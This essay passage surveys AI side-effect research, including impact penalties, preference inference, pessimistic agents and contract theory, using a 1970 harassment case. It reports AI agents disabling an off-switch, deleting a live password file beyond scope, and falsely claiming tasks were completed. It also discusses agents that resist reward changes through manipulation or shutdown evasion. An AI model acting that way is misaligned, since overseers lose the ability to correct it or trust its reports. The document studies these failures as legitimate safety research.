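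|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Third | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The scaled penalty is 0.6/2.7, or about 0.22. With Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, breaking the vase lowers the robot's reward by 0.15. A two-step delay in reaching a 1-point goal lowers the goal's discounted value by less than 0.01 at their default discount rate, so the robot walks around the vase.

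None of the three rewards was designed with vases in mind, and the second happens to favour a room with a broken vase. But a random reward has an even chance of giving its top score to a state with the vase intact, so the chance that five random rewards all fail to detect the damage is 1 in 32. Five were enough in Turner and colleagues' experiments. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others, including the one the designer should have specified.

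Neither method needs a feature or a weight for vases, but the robot's description of the world must distinguish an intact vase from a broken one. If the robot recorded only its own position, breaking the vase would change nothing it could measure. These penalties can therefore protect a latent consideration, even one that nobody has articulated, but only if it is reflected in the agent's states.

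### Choosing the baseline

An obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues show a problem with this baseline in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline takes it off the belt before the customer can eat it.

The designer could instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so the agent is penalized as long as the real vase stays intact. To avoid the penalty, it can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

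The stepwise baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, and putting it back counts as a new change. To catch delayed effects, the agent simulates a period of doing nothing after both the action and the inaction it is compared with. In Krakovna and colleagues' grids, relative reachability and attainable utility both avoided the bad behaviour with this baseline.

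Turner and colleagues tested their method on five grids. The full version passed all five, relative reachability with the never-acted baseline passed three, and an agent with no penalty passed two. One grid had a switch that would turn the agent off unless the agent disabled it within two steps. Versions that penalised only losses of ability disabled the switch, because an agent that stays on is more able to pursue its goals than one that is off. The full version also penalises gains, so it left the switch alone and was turned off. A version that learned without a model of its surroundings failed, because it looked only one step ahead and missed most of the effect.

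These results are from 2018 and 2019, and exact versions of the methods don't scale well. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which means 400 pairs for one vase and 1,600 for two. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still describes such measures as limited to fairly simple environments, partly because the agent has to observe the whole state. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method derived from this work that can use almost any scoring function in place of the learned values. It adjusts λ during use to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which presumably requires some way of recognising them.

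### Evidence in the state of a room

Impact penalties also discourage changes that people want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) try to separate wanted changes from unwanted ones by treating the present state as evidence of people's preferences. If a vase is still intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been taking care not to break it.

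The robot sees only the present state, s₀. It assumes that Alice has been acting there for some time, and it works out how probable s₀ would be if her reward had weights θ:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ over possible pasts of P(past and s₀ | θ)

Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have had a 30% chance of breaking it on each crossing, so the chance of it surviving all ten would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If she cared, it would almost certainly have survived. A robot that began with even odds now assigns a probability of about 97% that she cares. Shah and colleagues' algorithm finds the single best-fitting set of weights instead of a full posterior, and adds the resulting reward to the one the designer wrote.

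They compared it with following the written reward alone and with relative reachability:

| Test | Written reward | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train that moves by itself | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no reward written for it | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a new battery, with no reward written for it | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
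| Vase in a place Alice had no reason to pass | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

In the battery test, one of two batteries is gone and the train is running, so the robot concludes that Alice wants the train to run. It also concludes that she dislikes batteries, because a single state can't separate the two explanations. In the last test, the vase would have survived whether or not Alice cared about it, so its survival is no evidence that she did. The robot did avoid that vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because some possible starting points would have taken her past it.

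The method relies on a known model of how the world works and on features that the designer supplies, such as the number of broken vases. The designer gives this feature no weight, and the method infers one from the state of the room. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) describes a learned successor that behaves the same way in these environments. Shah and colleagues point out that the method misses preferences that people satisfy without effort. People want oxygen in the air, for example, but they didn't put it there.

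### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Learning to be cautious* describes a simple case in which an agent should be cautious even though it knows nothing about the danger. The agent earns 1 point for naming a handwritten digit correctly, nothing for a wrong answer, and 0.25 for pressing an eleventh button, whatever the picture. Then it sees a picture of a boot. If each of the ten digits is equally likely to earn the point, a guess is worth 0.1 on average, so the agent should press the eleventh button.

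Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that is cautious about every kind of novelty. Worst-case planning over a reward posterior covers only uncertainty about the reward, but this agent is uncertain about the whole world. It considers many world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, which here is the level of pessimism, and follows the plan with the best worst case among them. For example:

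| World-model | Probability | Value of a new plan | Value of a familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 30% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 2% | 0.9 | 0 |

At β = 0.5, the agent considers only A and takes the new plan. At β = 0.95, it also considers B and C and takes the familiar plan. At β = 0.99, it considers all four, and both plans have a worst case of 0. It then hands the decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe.

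The agent also hands control to the mentor when the mentor looks likely to do better. It samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.

The main theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes E for the first time, though the mentor might:

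1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The proof uses a doomsday copy of that model, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. The copy's prior probability divided by w is c, and this ratio stays the same until E happens because no earlier evidence can favour either model. If β is high enough to keep the copy among the models the agent considers, any plan that immediately causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then either finds a plan with a better worst case or hands over, even if nobody has defined E or knows that it is bad.

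The theorem assumes that the agent considers the true world-model. The agent must also consider the doomsday copy, so Cohen and Hutter include every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory, and cover only events that a program can detect within related limits. They also prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. Those results require that the agent consider the mentor's policy and that real rewards stay above some positive minimum.

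No computer could run this agent in a complex environment, because the set of world-models is far too large to update. The guarantee can also require extreme pessimism. If w is 1 in 1,000 and c is 1 in 100, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first would help, because the evidence would raise the probability of the true model.

In a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), Cohen says that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never do much better than people. Rohin Shah comments there that such an agent might always defer, and doubts that any method with no knowledge of human values can both rule out every catastrophe and be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. Cohen suggests approximating the agent with an adversary that looks for a simple world-model that fits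 past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. *Safety cases for Pessimism* develops this proposal and requires the adversary's model to fit the data almost as well as the best available model.

### Unrequested actions by language-model agents

Recent studies of language-model agents approach side effects differently. For each task, researchers specify what the user has authorised the agent to change, and they count any other change as a violation, whether or not it does harm. They therefore don't need to list what the agent might damage.

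*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this to 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. Across eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When a request was ambiguous, they acted without asking 38.8% of the time, despite instructions to ask. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across models, which differed much less in how often they achieved the goal.

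Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked four coding agents to tidy a folder. Two of its five files were rubbish, but another held the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and three of the agents deleted it. Across 76 such scenarios, removing a statement of what the user had consented to raised one model's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. In a larger test that also varied several other things, the effect for that model was only 2.6 percentage points. *SNARE* (2026) extends this line of work to 1,000 scenarios and 10,000 runs.

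The software around the model mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, which was permissive in this test, and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed at least as many tasks as the others, though Qu and colleagues left out its runs that timed out.

Asking for confirmation sometimes interferes with the task. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, instructing three models to confirm their actions cut unauthorised changes by 52–71%, but also lowered the share of goals they achieved by 13–17 percentage points. A narrower check applies only to actions the agent can't undo. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. The researchers blocked destructive actions until the agent cited new evidence or a user confirmed a second time, which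 reduced over-correction from 41.9% to 11.9%.

Agents don't reliably take this care on their own. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) examines agents that repeat an action, such as sending an email, after an unclear error. They were no more careful when the action was irreversible, and they reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated something. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained agents learned to ask which of several contacts the user meant.

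These measurements also miss harm caused by authorised changes. If a manager asks an agent to fill Friday's roster, the agent stays within scope even if it puts Connie Korbel on shift with the man who keeps pressuring her.

### A wrong that is already normal

All of these methods compare the agent's behaviour with something that already exists, such as the present state, the result of doing nothing, or a mentor's habits. They can guard against new harms, but if the existing arrangement is harmful, they help to preserve it.

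If doing nothing leaves last month's roster in force, attainable utility preservation with the stepwise baseline does not penalize the scheduling agent of 1970 for keeping Korbel where she is, however ill that makes her, because doing nothing would have the same effect. Moving her might gain the agent 0.02 by reducing her sick days, but also change the values it could attain under three auxiliary rewards from 10, 8 and 6 to 9, 8 and 7. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 2/24, or about 0.06, which is more than the gain, so the agent leaves her there. Relative reachability might allow the move, since a roster is easy to change back, but it would give the agent no reason to make it.

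The starting-state baseline would at least count a resignation as a change. But an agent could reduce the penalty for that change by making it harder to resign, much as the restaurant agent takes away the sushi.

Shah and colleagues' inference does worse here, because the longer a wrong has lasted, the more confident the agent becomes that people don't mind it. Suppose a manager who minded the harassment would have had a 50% chance of separating the people involved at each yearly review. After ten years without a change, an agent that began with even odds is 99.9% sure that he doesn't mind. The manager may well not mind, but the agent would treat his indifference as what people want. It infers approval of the harassment, as it does of the vase, from the fact that it has lasted for years.

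Cohen and Hutter's theorem doesn't protect against assignments that lead to harassment, because such assignments have happened before. It doesn't even stop the agent from making them more common. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails with a fair coin, heads gives more reward, and the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

The theorem can also work against the women. Its proof doesn't assume that E is bad, so E could be the first roster that keeps every woman away from the men who harass her. If the manager is the mentor and would never draw up such a roster, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either. Cohen and Hutter call a corollary of the theorem "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do".

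These methods have nearly the same effect as holding unmentioned attributes fixed, which has some value. If the agent found that it could save money by scheduling young women alone with a supervisor on night shifts, and this had not been done before, these methods would give it a reason not to.

### Other baselines, reversibility and later correction

A defender can reply that the baseline doesn't have to be existing practice. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so the stepwise baseline never penalises the agent for spilling coffee. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that works for every task.

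The scheduling agent's default could be the roster that the workers would choose for themselves. The agent would then incur a penalty for assigning Korbel to the man she avoids, and nobody would need the term "sexual harassment". This reply seems to me the most promising, but it moves the problem to whoever sets the default, and the manager would probably have chosen the existing roster.

Shah and colleagues suggest treating the present state as the work of several people with different goals, and asking Alice when the inferred reward conflicts with the written one. The first suggestion could help if the records show the women's own efforts to change their shifts. How well the second works depends on who is asked.

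Another reply is to keep actions reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions into those that can be undone exactly, those that can only be compensated for, and those that allow neither. It argues that a better planner can't remove the downside of irreversible steps, so designers have to change the tools or postpone those steps. An employer could try each new roster for a week and let any worker reverse it, which would make improvements less risky.

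But leaving things alone can also have irreversible results. Carmita Wood couldn't undo her illness, and a woman who resigned might not get her job back. An agent that ignores whatever would have happened without it ignores these losses. An agent that tries to prevent every irreversible event also stops people from eating their sushi, since eating it can't be undone. To prevent the losses but allow the meal, an agent needs some information about what people want, which these methods were meant to do without.

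Turner and colleagues accept this limit in their reply, which describes reward design as a repeated game in which the designer writes a reward, sees what the agent does and corrects the reward. In the meantime, the agent has to keep that correction possible, which is why their penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. On this view, the scheduling agent of 1970 doesn't need to recognise harassment, as long as it avoids destroying whatever people would later use to deal with it, such as records that show who worked for whom, and accepts a new reward when they write one.

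An agent that merged those records into monthly totals could no longer pursue many possible goals, so attainable utility preservation could discourage the merger, provided some of the auxiliary rewards depended on the details. An employer who learned of the problem in 1975 could then look through the records and change the reward. Until someone asked for that correction, the agent would keep issuing the same rosters.

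## Treating a reward as an incomplete contract

People left gaps in their instructions to each other long before they wrote rewards for AI agents. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) look at how economics and law deal with those gaps and ask what reward designers can learn from those fields.

In economics, an agent is anyone who acts for somebody else, the principal. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, so that the agent always had reason to do what the principal wants. Real contracts are incomplete even when they look complete. In one of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples, a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably didn't mean that the farmer must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten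 peas.

A complete contract corresponds to a reward function that gives the right number for every state and action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers can't write one, and call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They want designers to look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

### Why contracts and rewards have gaps

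They pair the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in rewards. The last column below adds whether each reason could explain the absence of something that nobody can yet state:

| Gaps in contracts | Gaps in rewards | Applies to an unarticulated consideration? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | The same, leading to side effects | Yes |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly | Partly |
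| Nobody can describe or verify the circumstance | No known technique can learn the reward | Yes |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward | Yes, if someone later notices the gap |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The designer expects a third party to fill it | Only if the third party can recognise it |
| A party gains by leaving something out | The designer hides information from the agent, or the agent protects its reward | Rarely |

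The effort of writing a reward only partly explains why one written for a workplace in 1970 would leave out harassment. A manager with unlimited time could have written a thousand pages and still omitted it, though spending some of that time talking to the women might have helped. Strategic omission usually requires someone who understands what is missing and keeps quiet about it. A supervisor who harassed women did have a reason to keep it out of the records, and he could see that without a general concept of harassment.

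Some parties to a contract leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. A designer faces the same choice between releasing an agent now and waiting for better information. Leaving a gap is a sensible way to make room for a term nobody can yet state, but the parties still have to notice when they need it.

### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Residual control is the right to make decisions that a contract doesn't cover. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) illustrates it with a power plant next to a coal mine. Their contract requires pure coal but can't list every impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows it. The mine's owner can then demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because the plant has no other supplier nearby. A plant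 owner who expects this may decide not to depend on the mine in the first place.

The plant can avoid the problem by buying the mine, but ownership has costs too. Suppose the plant could spend 6 on a boiler suited to this mine's coal, which would add 10 to their joint profit. The mine's manager could spend 2 on developing an idea that would add 3. The contract can't cover either investment, and whoever lacks control has to bargain and ends up with half of what their own investment adds:

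| Owner of the mine | Plant's return on the boiler | Manager's return on the idea | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5, so it doesn't invest | 3, so she invests | 1 |
| Plant | 10, so it invests | 1.5, so she doesn't invest | 4 |

The plant should own the mine here because the plant's investment matters more. If the agent's investment matters more, it may be best to sell the business to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of each decision.

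Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to giving an AI agent people's true utility function. Nobody can do that, but a designer could reward the agent for wider results as well as its immediate task. For example, a system that labels photographs could also earn rewards for advertising revenue, staff recruitment and good publicity. When Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, the company probably did worse on all three measures, so they carried some information about a value missing from the task's own reward.

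In 1970 this would have helped the women much less. An agent rewarded with the employer's whole profit would have counted the cost of replacing those who resigned, but it would still have kept a roster that brought in 5 points more and cost 3 in extra resignations. There was little risk of a lawsuit or bad publicity to add to that cost.

The designer could instead give residual control to the women. If any worker could swap out of a shift without giving a reason, Connie Korbel could have avoided the man who kept pressuring her, and nobody would have had to describe the problem or put a number on it. This seems to me the most useful of the economic ideas for handling an unarticulated consideration, because residual control covers whatever the contract omits.

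Economists usually assign control to maximise joint profit, which does not protect people outside the contract. Hart describes work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny on private prisons. The government's contracts cover food, hygiene and health care in detail but are much less complete about the use of force and the quality of guards. A contractor can therefore save money by hiring unqualified guards, and there is some evidence of more violence in private prisons. A government that owns the prison can forbid such hiring, but the prisoners have no control in either case.

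### Weaker rewards for what can be measured

Another result concerns agents with several tasks. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) explains it with an example from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a teacher can raise test scores or encourage creativity. The school can measure only the scores, and if it ties pay to them, the teacher may neglect creativity. A fixed salary can therefore be better, even though it gives the teacher less reason to work hard.

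Suppose the benefit to pupils is the number of hours spent on test preparation multiplied by the number spent on creativity. On a fixed salary, the teacher works eight hours and splits them equally, for a benefit of 4 × 4 = 16. With a bonus for test scores, the teacher works twelve hours but spends eleven of them on test preparation, so the benefit falls to 11 × 1 = 11.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes describes a similar shift of resources. The remedy here is to reward the measured task less than one could, or not at all. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed so that a less reliable reward for accommodating other drivers can have some effect on how it drives.

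The remedy works for the teacher because a teacher on a fixed salary is still willing to do some of each task. An agent that only maximises its reward lacks that willingness unless the designer builds it in. Halving every weight in the scheduling agent's reward would change nothing, because the same roster would still score highest. Halving only the weight on output would give attendance and pay costs relatively more influence over the roster, which would help the women only by luck. Weaker rewards are more promising for an agent that also has some tendency to act as people do, because a weaker reward has less power to override that tendency.

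### Authority, information and renegotiation

A boss can have the right to make a decision without knowing enough to make it. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call the right to decide "formal authority" and the ability to get one's choice carried out "real authority". In the model that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from them, a well-informed boss overrules the agent more often, so the agent has less reason to gather information.

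Suppose an agent can spend 2 to find a project it would value at 5. If it expects the boss to overrule it 70% of the time, the search is worth 1.5 to the agent, so it doesn't search. If the boss knows less and overrules it 30% of the time, the search is worth 3.5, so the agent searches. The boss may therefore gain by staying uninformed. Similarly, an AI agent's behaviour can depend on what it believes its overseer knows, as well as on how often people have intervened before. Designers also face a trade-off between informing the overseer and keeping the agent motivated to learn.

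The employer of 1970 had the opposite problem. The manager had formal authority over the rosters but knew too little to use it against harassment, so the scheduling agent held real authority, as did the supervisor during a shift. Keeping the manager uninformed would not have made the agent more likely to discover what was wrong, because its reward gave it no reason to look.

Renegotiation raises the question of whether an AI agent has anything to bargain over. Employees have their own interests, and a contract has to give them reasons to serve the employer's. A designer chooses an AI agent's goal, so in principle the two share it. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that once the agent maximises a written reward that differs from what people want, each side may act at the other's expense. They call such an agent weakly strategic. A strongly strategic agent would also resist changes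 to its reward, for example by manipulating people or evading shutdown.

A contract sets the starting point for any later bargaining. Suppose the contract lets the mine deliver high-ash coal. If switching to low-ash coal would cost the mine 2 and be worth 8 to the plant, the mine can ask for any price between 2 and 8. A strongly strategic agent might likewise need compensation before it accepts a better reward. If it expects 10 points under the old reward and 3 under the new one, it would need 7 points to be no worse off. It would also have a reason to raise that figure before anyone tried to change the reward. Designers who foresee this can choose a first reward that keeps the later compensation small, though Carey's results on compensating an agent for shutdown suggest that this could easily go wrong.

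The agent's willingness to ask for help might indicate whether its goals conflict with people's, because an agent whose goals differ more loses more when people overrule it. But it could ask often about minor choices and proceed alone when it disagrees with people.

The scheduling agent has no such stake, as long as it accepts a new reward when someone writes one. In this respect, it would have been easier to correct than a supervisor who benefited from the old arrangement.

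### Contracts over things nobody can describe

Some economists deny that a contract is worse just because the parties can't describe every contingency in advance. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that people ultimately care about payoffs. If they can foresee their possible gains and losses, and the probability of each, they can write the contract in terms of those payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

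In a simple case, a seller will supply a good that neither side can yet describe. The right good will be worth v to the buyer, and any other good nothing. Under the contract, the seller describes a good once the circumstances are clear, and the buyer either accepts it and pays v or rejects it and pays nothing, so the seller gets paid only for the right good. The two sides can divide the gains however they like through a payment at the start.

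When payment depends on something a court can't check, the contract has to give people a reason to tell the truth. Hart adapts Maskin and Tirole's method to the coal mine. Suppose the manager's true cost is 60 but she reports 80 to get a higher price. The plant challenges her, claiming the cost is 60. She pays a fine to a third party and then gets an offer to supply coal at 70, halfway between the two figures. Accepting earns her 10 if her cost is 60 but would lose her 10 if it were 80, so if she accepts, she reveals that she lied, and the plant receives the fine. If she declines, the plant pays a fine for a false challenge. A manager who expects this reports her true cost.

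Maskin and Tirole prove that under certain conditions such methods do as well as a contract between people who could describe everything. Among these conditions, both parties must learn the relevant payoffs afterwards, and they must either be able to commit not to renegotiate or be averse to risk. Details that don't affect the payoffs must also not be needed as evidence.

They give an example where that last condition fails. A worker's widget comes out blue if the worker makes an effort and red otherwise, and the buyer doesn't care about colour. If the parties can foresee the colours, the contract can pay for blue widgets and protect the worker from bad luck. If they can't, pay has to depend on quality, which depends partly on chance. Asking the parties about the colour later doesn't help, since neither has any stake in it by then.

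The theorem helps less with an unarticulated consideration than it first appears to. A right to reject shifts would have worked for Korbel much like the buyer's right to reject goods. But the theorem assumes that both sides know the payoffs afterwards, and the manager did not know what the shifts were like for Korbel. Few workers could have paid a large fine. A woman starting a job would also have had to estimate how bad it might become and how likely that was.

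Maskin (2002) concedes in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* that foreseeing payoffs may be too much to expect of real people. An AI designer faces the same difficulty, because the theorem takes payoffs and probabilities as given.

Renegotiation causes a separate problem because, when a fine of 100 is about to go to a third party, the two sides would rather split it. A party that expects a share may then make a valid challenge fail. Maskin replaces the fine with a lottery in which one side is equally likely to pay or receive a large sum. A risk-averse party dreads the lottery, while the other side gains nothing from it on average. In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Oliver Hart and John Moore respond with a model in which the contract stays incomplete. Hart later says the model relies on uncomfortably strong assumptions, such as indifference to risk and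 no use of third parties.

Hart's main objection is that if these methods worked for real people, some contracts would contain them, and eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper Hart knew of none that did. Hart concludes that economists have to give up the assumption of full rationality. Tirole (1999) had already discussed the tension between that assumption and the idea that people find contracts costly to write. *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Aghion and Holden, 2011) suggests that limited rationality may be the central issue.

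In the approach Hart adopted instead, people who feel unfairly treated hold back effort while staying within the contract. Suppose a contract lets a buyer choose any price from 10 to 16, and the buyer chooses 10. The seller feels shortchanged by 6 and retaliates, for instance by lowering quality. In laboratory experiments, sellers often did this when the buyer had a choice and rarely when the contract fixed the price at about 10. Held-back effort might show up in the scheduling agent's records, but the agent could easily misread it, as Lou's boss did when he described her in her file as a poor worker.

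### The mover and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI researchers have more to learn from contract law than from the economics of contracts. Their main example is another robot that breaks a vase, in this case while carrying boxes. A human mover paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though the contract has no clause about vases.

The difference is that the mover's contract includes more than its written terms. Courts and custom add implied terms, one of which is that movers don't smash the customer's things. A mover who ignored it might have to pay for the vase, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Implied terms protect the mover too. If the customer locks the door halfway through, nobody would expect the mover to finish the job. Both sides can sign a short contract because they know roughly how other people would fill the gaps.

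Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want agents that can consult this background of law and custom. They don't propose building in one community's norms, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. What an agent needs is the ability to predict how a community would judge an action in its context, and a reason to avoid actions it would condemn. They don't give a formula, but a simple version would be

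total reward = written reward − λ × P(the community would judge the action wrongful)

where λ sets how much disapproval counts. Suppose going straight through the vase saves 3 points and λ is 10. With invented probabilities, three situations based on the paper come out like this:

| Situation | Chance of disapproval | Penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boxes | 90% | 9 | Walk round |
| Medical supplies for an emergency | 10% | 1 | Go straight |
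| Medical supplies, but the patients hold the vase sacred | 80% | 8 | Walk round |

An impact penalty would treat the broken vase much the same in all three cases. The agent in the table responds to the reasons people would give, so the designer doesn't need to list vases, emergencies or sacred objects.

Fines and dismissal are hard to apply to an AI, so the penalty in the formula serves the same purpose as guilt and shame in people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also distinguish learning norms from learning preferences. A preference belongs to one person, whereas a norm is a lasting pattern in how a group behaves and what it punishes. Asking the customer which rooms they like best wouldn't reveal what movers owe to customers in general.

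### Written guidance for language models

Language models are trained on a lot of text about what people condemn, so they are much better placed than the box-carrying robot to guess implied terms. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) apply the contract analogy to these models in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*. They treat the model's action and the reward for it as the contract, and argue that a reward learned from people's choices covers only the situations those people saw. For example, a model asked for ideas for an evening out might recommend a bar in a place where alcohol is forbidden.

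Norms also change. Many employers considered remote work unprofessional before the pandemic, and a model trained mainly on older text could repeat that view. Researchers have built collections of social norms but have done little to test whether these improve models, and existing models mostly reflect Western values.

AI companies now also write long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) described the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2026 revision relies more on judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

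OpenAI's revised Model Spec looks a lot like an incomplete contract. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both. This order determines who decides much of what the document leaves open. A new section covers what the model should infer from context, such as earlier conversations. The model is also now expected to follow relevant social norms by default, and this default is close to an implied term in a contract. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

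Relying more on judgement makes the result less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show the model what to do when considerations conflict. Courts have the same problem with precedents from easy cases.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models contains a few absolute prohibitions, but otherwise mostly explains reasons and leaves decisions to judgement. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to use the reading that makes the whole document most coherent, much as many judges fill gaps in a statute. Anthropic also asks Claude to keep a strong default of conventional behaviour, but hopes that if Claude comes to understand an ethical question better than people do, it will use legitimate argument to help them understand it too.

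The company still has to train the model to follow such a document. Stanczak and colleagues describe an early method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. Anything the training fails to convey is another gap, even if the document includes it.

Guidance of this kind would have supported two different responses in the workplace of 1970. A model following the social norms of the time would have treated the rosters as normal. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's value of care also includes attention to affected people's circumstances, which might have led a model to investigate why so many women were leaving. A model following Anthropic's document might have kept to the usual roster while reporting the pattern to the manager. Either approach would improve on a reward with three features, but only if the model first identified the pattern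 as worth raising.

Stanczak and colleagues warn against taking the contract analogy too literally. It suggests two clear parties and a document for experts to complete, which draws attention away from who gets to write it. They want the people affected to take part continuously. One reason, which bears directly on unarticulated considerations, is that people can feel a practice is wrong before they can explain why, and often work out the reason in conversation, as Farley's class did in 1974.

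### What the law could have supplied in 1970

An implied term reflects what a community already expects and is prepared to enforce. Suppose the scheduling agent of 1970 used the formula from the vase example, again with λ at 10. If it estimated a 1% chance that the community would condemn it for putting Korbel on shift with the man who pressured her, the penalty would be 0.1, and the agent would still choose that roster if it gained half a point. The 1% estimate might well have been accurate, in which case better prediction would not have helped Korbel.

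The answer depends partly on which community the agent consults. The bartenders who invented car trouble so that Korbel could leave evidently thought she needed protection. An agent that had learned the bar staff's norms might have moved her, while one that had learned the norms of managers and judges would not. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's mover doesn't face this problem, because nearly everyone agrees that it shouldn't break vases.

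A defender of the legal approach can reply that courts not only enforce existing customs but also apply old principles to new cases. One American court did this for a woman worker before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Olga Monge, a factory worker in New Hampshire, said that her foreman turned hostile after she refused to go out with him, and that she lost her job as a result. In *Monge v. Beebe Rubber Co.* (1974), the state's Supreme Court applied the general idea of bad faith to her case. It ruled that an employer who fires someone out of bad faith or malice breaches the employment contract, even if either side could normally end it at any time.

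Most of the later development came from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employers from discriminating because of sex and was already in force in 1970. Paulette Barnes, who worked for the Environmental Protection Agency, sued under Title VII after she refused her supervisor's advances and lost her job. The trial judge dismissed the claim in 1974, reasoning that she had suffered for refusing an affair and not for being a woman. In *Barnes v. Costle* (1977), the appeals court reversed because the supervisor would not have made the same demand of a man.

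So the principle was available in 1970, and a sufficiently good legal reasoner could have applied it. This supports agents that reason from a community's principles more than agents that predict what the community will punish, the kind Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly describe. An agent trained to predict trial courts in the mid-1970s would have done well by expecting the women to lose, as most did in the early cases Baker studied.

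Judges also could not have corrected their view of harassment if Barnes and others had not brought cases, and an agent that waits for courts to settle a question depends on such people too. Even then, the law changed in stages. The early successful claims came from women who had lost something definite, usually a job. The Supreme Court did not recognise a claim based on a hostile working environment alone until *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), when it drew on earlier rulings about racial harassment. The principle in *Barnes* would probably not have been enough to help Korbel as long as she kept her job and her pay.

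## Reasoning about considerations nobody has conceived

A worker in 1970 might have suspected that the law and her contract both left something out, without being able to say what. Statisticians and philosophers of science face a general version of her problem when they try to give a probability to a hypothesis nobody has thought of.

### The catch-all hypothesis

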